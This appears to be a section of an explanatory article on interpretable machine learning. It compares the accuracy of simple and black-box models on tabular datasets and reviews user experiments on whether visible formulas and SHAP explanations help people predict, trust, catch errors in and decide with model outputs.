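Elhadri and colleagues' test results for older models show how much the loss in accuracy varies. They measured accuracy with the macro F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more members of each class with fewer false alarms. The score weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
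| German credit | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Bank customers leaving | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Gesture phases | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |

On the German credit data, logistic regression loses 0.015 in accuracy, which is within the variation between test splits. Rudin expects simple models to do well on noisy tabular data like this. The loss on census income is also small.

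For bank customers and car ratings, logistic regression does badly but a tree comes close to XGBoost. An analyst who tried only a linear model would wrongly conclude that these problems need a black box. For gestures and forest cover, neither readable model comes close to XGBoost. Both datasets consist of raw measurements with several classes, and such classes usually depend on combinations of many measurements. The tree's score of 0.844 on forest cover may also overstate how accurate a readable model can be, because a tree that accurate on half a million rows is probably too large to follow.

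Billa and colleagues compared methods for predicting numerical outcomes. All the methods performed about equally well when a single feature was strongly related to the outcome, but linear models did worse than the others when the relationship was curved. Symbolic regression did very well on small samples but worsened relative to the other methods as the number of rows grew, probably because its penalty on complexity kept the formula short even when the data could support a longer one.

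Even a black box that ranks high on benchmarks can miss a simple pattern in a particular table. Neuralk-AI tested ten foundation models on an artificial table with eight features and 5% of the labels flipped. The table followed the odd-number rule from the last section, which can be written in one sentence. The highest achievable accuracy was 95.4%. Four models reached it or came close, but Kumo-Tabular got only 67.4% and the other five did worse.

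Foundation models make it much easier to measure how much accuracy a simple model gives up. A hospital that uses a scorecard can quickly run a foundation model on the same held-out patients. If the two AUCs are nearly equal and the sample is large enough to detect a difference that would matter, the hospital can keep the scorecard. If the foundation model's AUC is 0.03 higher, the scorecard is missing something. The hospital can then look for a nonlinear effect or interaction to add before deciding whether the remaining gap justifies using a black box.

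## Whether readable models and explanations help their users

Experiments only partly support the idea that readable models and explanations help their users. A hospital that keeps its scorecard over a slightly more accurate foundation model expects doctors to benefit from reading it, and companies that add SHAP values to a black box promise a similar benefit. People can often predict the output of a small, visible formula better than that of a hidden one. But in two detailed experiments on tabular data, neither visible formulas nor SHAP values clearly improved decisions. Visible formulas often made people worse at correcting a large error, and some versions of SHAP made people more confident with no clear gain in accuracy.

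### Four outcomes

Researchers in this field measure at least four outcomes:

1. Whether people can predict the model's output for a new case.
2. Whether they trust the model, either by saying so or by following its predictions.
3. Whether they notice when it is badly wrong.
4. Whether they make better decisions than they would with the prediction alone.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) asks its 340 participants both to give the output for a case and to name a change to the case that would alter the output.

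Success on one outcome doesn't guarantee success on another. If a scorecard gave every patient one point, users could easily predict its output, but it would be useless. More trust helps only when the model is right. Some studies also measure users' opinions about the fourth outcome instead of the outcome itself. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a questionnaire that asks users whether explanations would help them make a more accurate diagnosis. The answers show what users expect, not whether their diagnoses improve.

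### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured these outcomes separately in four experiments with 3,800 lay people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and for ordinary apartments the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction.

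In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those shown the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. (This and the effect sizes below are conversions from the published test statistics.) They also reported more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature version, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not follow it any more closely, although doing so would have helped. People with any version of the model were more accurate than a group without one, but less accurate than the model alone.

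To test whether people notice errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the apartment had, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to that prediction than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.19 standard deviations, and 0.34 in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

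This harm was easy to remove. It disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, showing the coefficients did harm again (about 0.36 standard deviations) unless the screen warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. They also suspected that people who could work out the model's inflated prediction had anchored on their own guess of it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the harm recurred in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask for such guesses.

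In the first two experiments, people shown the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting its output for ordinary apartments. Their own estimates were also the furthest from the formula's and had the largest errors, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. Correlated features may partly explain it. The formula gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to allow for its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms, and people may have thought this was a mistake. The results favour short formulas over long ones, but they are evidence against the idea that people who can read a formula will catch its errors.

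### When a hidden model is as easy to predict

Seeing how a model works doesn't always help people predict its output either. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school staff used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and the real estate workers used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one readable model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and one random forest, with or without SHAP values. They predicted each model's output for one case and named its most important feature. Neither task showed a significant difference between readable models and forests, and people found the readable models more confusing.

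This is weaker evidence of equality than it looks. Each comparison had only 160 answers per side, so it would miss a true gap of 10 percentage points about half the time. People who used a forest also saw its overall feature-importance scores, so they had an explanation even without SHAP. Those scores may be enough to guess a yes-or-no output, though not a price.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their question about the most important feature was flawed. They showed people a single case but asked about the model as a whole, which confused some participants. Still, the answers showed that people misread decision trees, often naming the feature at the top of the tree whether or not it mattered most.

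Bell and colleagues add that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. In the housing task, inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses. Of the houses the best black box flagged, 85% were above the price threshold, compared with 78% for the best readable model. But that black box was a boosted-tree model, while participants used a forest, which reached 78%, no better than the decision tree.

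*Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (2021) compares users' perceptions of five common algorithms on four datasets. Perceived explainability varied with the application and did not show the often-assumed steady decline as performance rises. These perceptions don't measure how well anyone could predict or check the models.

### Data scientists looking for planted faults

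Data scientists should be better than lay people at finding a model's faults. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* by planting faults in census data. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Six saw the curves of an additive model, and five saw SHAP charts for boosted trees.

The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made predictions spike at that age. Four of the eleven participants noticed something odd. One of the others saw that age 38 had the largest effect and decided that this "makes sense". Only three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education. Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

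In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, those who used the additive model answered more factual questions about their charts correctly than those who used SHAP, and with less mental effort. But hardly anyone fully understood the charts. For each of the three chart types, no more than 6% could accurately describe what the score axis measured.

The researchers rearranged the feature names for about half of the people surveyed, so that the least important features appeared the most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, and those with the additive model became more sceptical than those with SHAP. It did not change how ready they thought the model was for deployment.

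The survey is good evidence that additive models are easier to read than SHAP charts, although one of the researchers was Rich Caruana, who had built the additive pneumonia model. It can't show whether either tool was better than having no tool, because every participant had one.

### SHAP values in credit, health and fraud cases

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared people's decisions with and without explanations. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on credit, income, maternal health and card fraud. They saw a model's risk score, either alone or with a chart of the four largest Shapley values and short written reasons. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight versions of the Shapley value, including the interventional and conditional ones. Participants decided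 whether each case was a risk, reported their confidence, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

No version made decisions significantly more accurate. Conditional SHAP barely changed the odds of a correct decision (odds ratio 0.99) but multiplied the odds of higher confidence by 1.58. If people had felt strongly confident in half of the cases without an explanation, this would raise the share to 61%. Interventional SHAP had no significant effect on confidence. The version people rated clearest ignores correlations even more thoroughly than interventional SHAP does, because it draws each unknown feature separately.

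The result for accuracy is imprecise. For conditional SHAP, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.4. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, this interval means they could be right 73% to 85% of the time with one. The experiment could therefore have missed a useful benefit or a serious harm.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the extra confidence as a sign of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine. This is plausible, but higher confidence doesn't show that people agreed with wrong scores more often. They also found that confidence was lower when explanations concentrated on fewer features. Every chart showed four features, so this is only weak evidence against short explanations.

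Explanations have improved decisions in at least one other kind of task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to recognise deceptive texts. All three kinds of explanation reliably made them more accurate. People did poorly without an explanation, which left a lot of room for improvement.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a larger experiment by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, including wrong ones, although people working with the system still did better than the system alone.

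### Clinicians' approval and clinicians' decisions

Several recent medical studies measure only whether clinicians like an explanation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increases trust in the model. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP favourably, but the paper warns against treating their ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

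Users can approve of an explanation without understanding it. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, although one clinician admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Another liked the chart because its top feature was the one they would have guessed. Bhatt and colleagues found that companies also judged explanations by whether they matched expectations.

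*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) comes closer to measuring decisions. In this experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians decided about blood products for surgical patients in written cases, before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values only or no explanation. The study measured acceptance, which does not establish whether decisions improved, because accepting wrong advice makes a decision worse.

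The format of an explanation may matter more to users than the scores it contains. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compares SHAP with another method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more, but this was largely because they preferred text to charts. A written clinical explanation could have a similar advantage over a SHAP chart, whatever its content.

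Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations also did harm in some situations in a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and lay people. Participants judged images, so the result may not carry over to tabular data.

### Trained staff, developers and auditors

A defender of transparency could argue that people who price a dozen apartments are unlike doctors or loan officers who use the same model every day. Nagendran, Festor and Faisal (2024) note that few tests of explanations have involved clinicians, and few of those used realistic settings. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied sonographers, also consider it poorly understood how explanations affect clinical decisions.

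Experience seems to help people read explanations. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants, and practice made people faster but not more accurate. That study had only five analysts and no long-term follow-up, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from months of use.

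A readable model can also help its developers, even if they never make the individual decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew from reading their model's coefficients that extra bathrooms would distort its predictions, and they say a black box would have been harder to debug. A developer who finds such a fault can fix it once for every later user, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites earlier research in which people who understood a model better were also better at debugging it. But developers still have to look for faults, and most of the data scientists in the census test accepted the spike at age 38.

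An auditor checking whether a lender's formula uses race needs an accurate account of the formula, and so does an applicant looking for a wrong entry in her file. Experiments on doctors' or analysts' decisions don't measure the benefit to these people, so they can't be evidence against it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who make the decisions could record their own estimate first, get a warning about unusual cases, and see the model's formula only on request. The third and fourth experiments support the first two ideas, but neither let participants ask for the formula.
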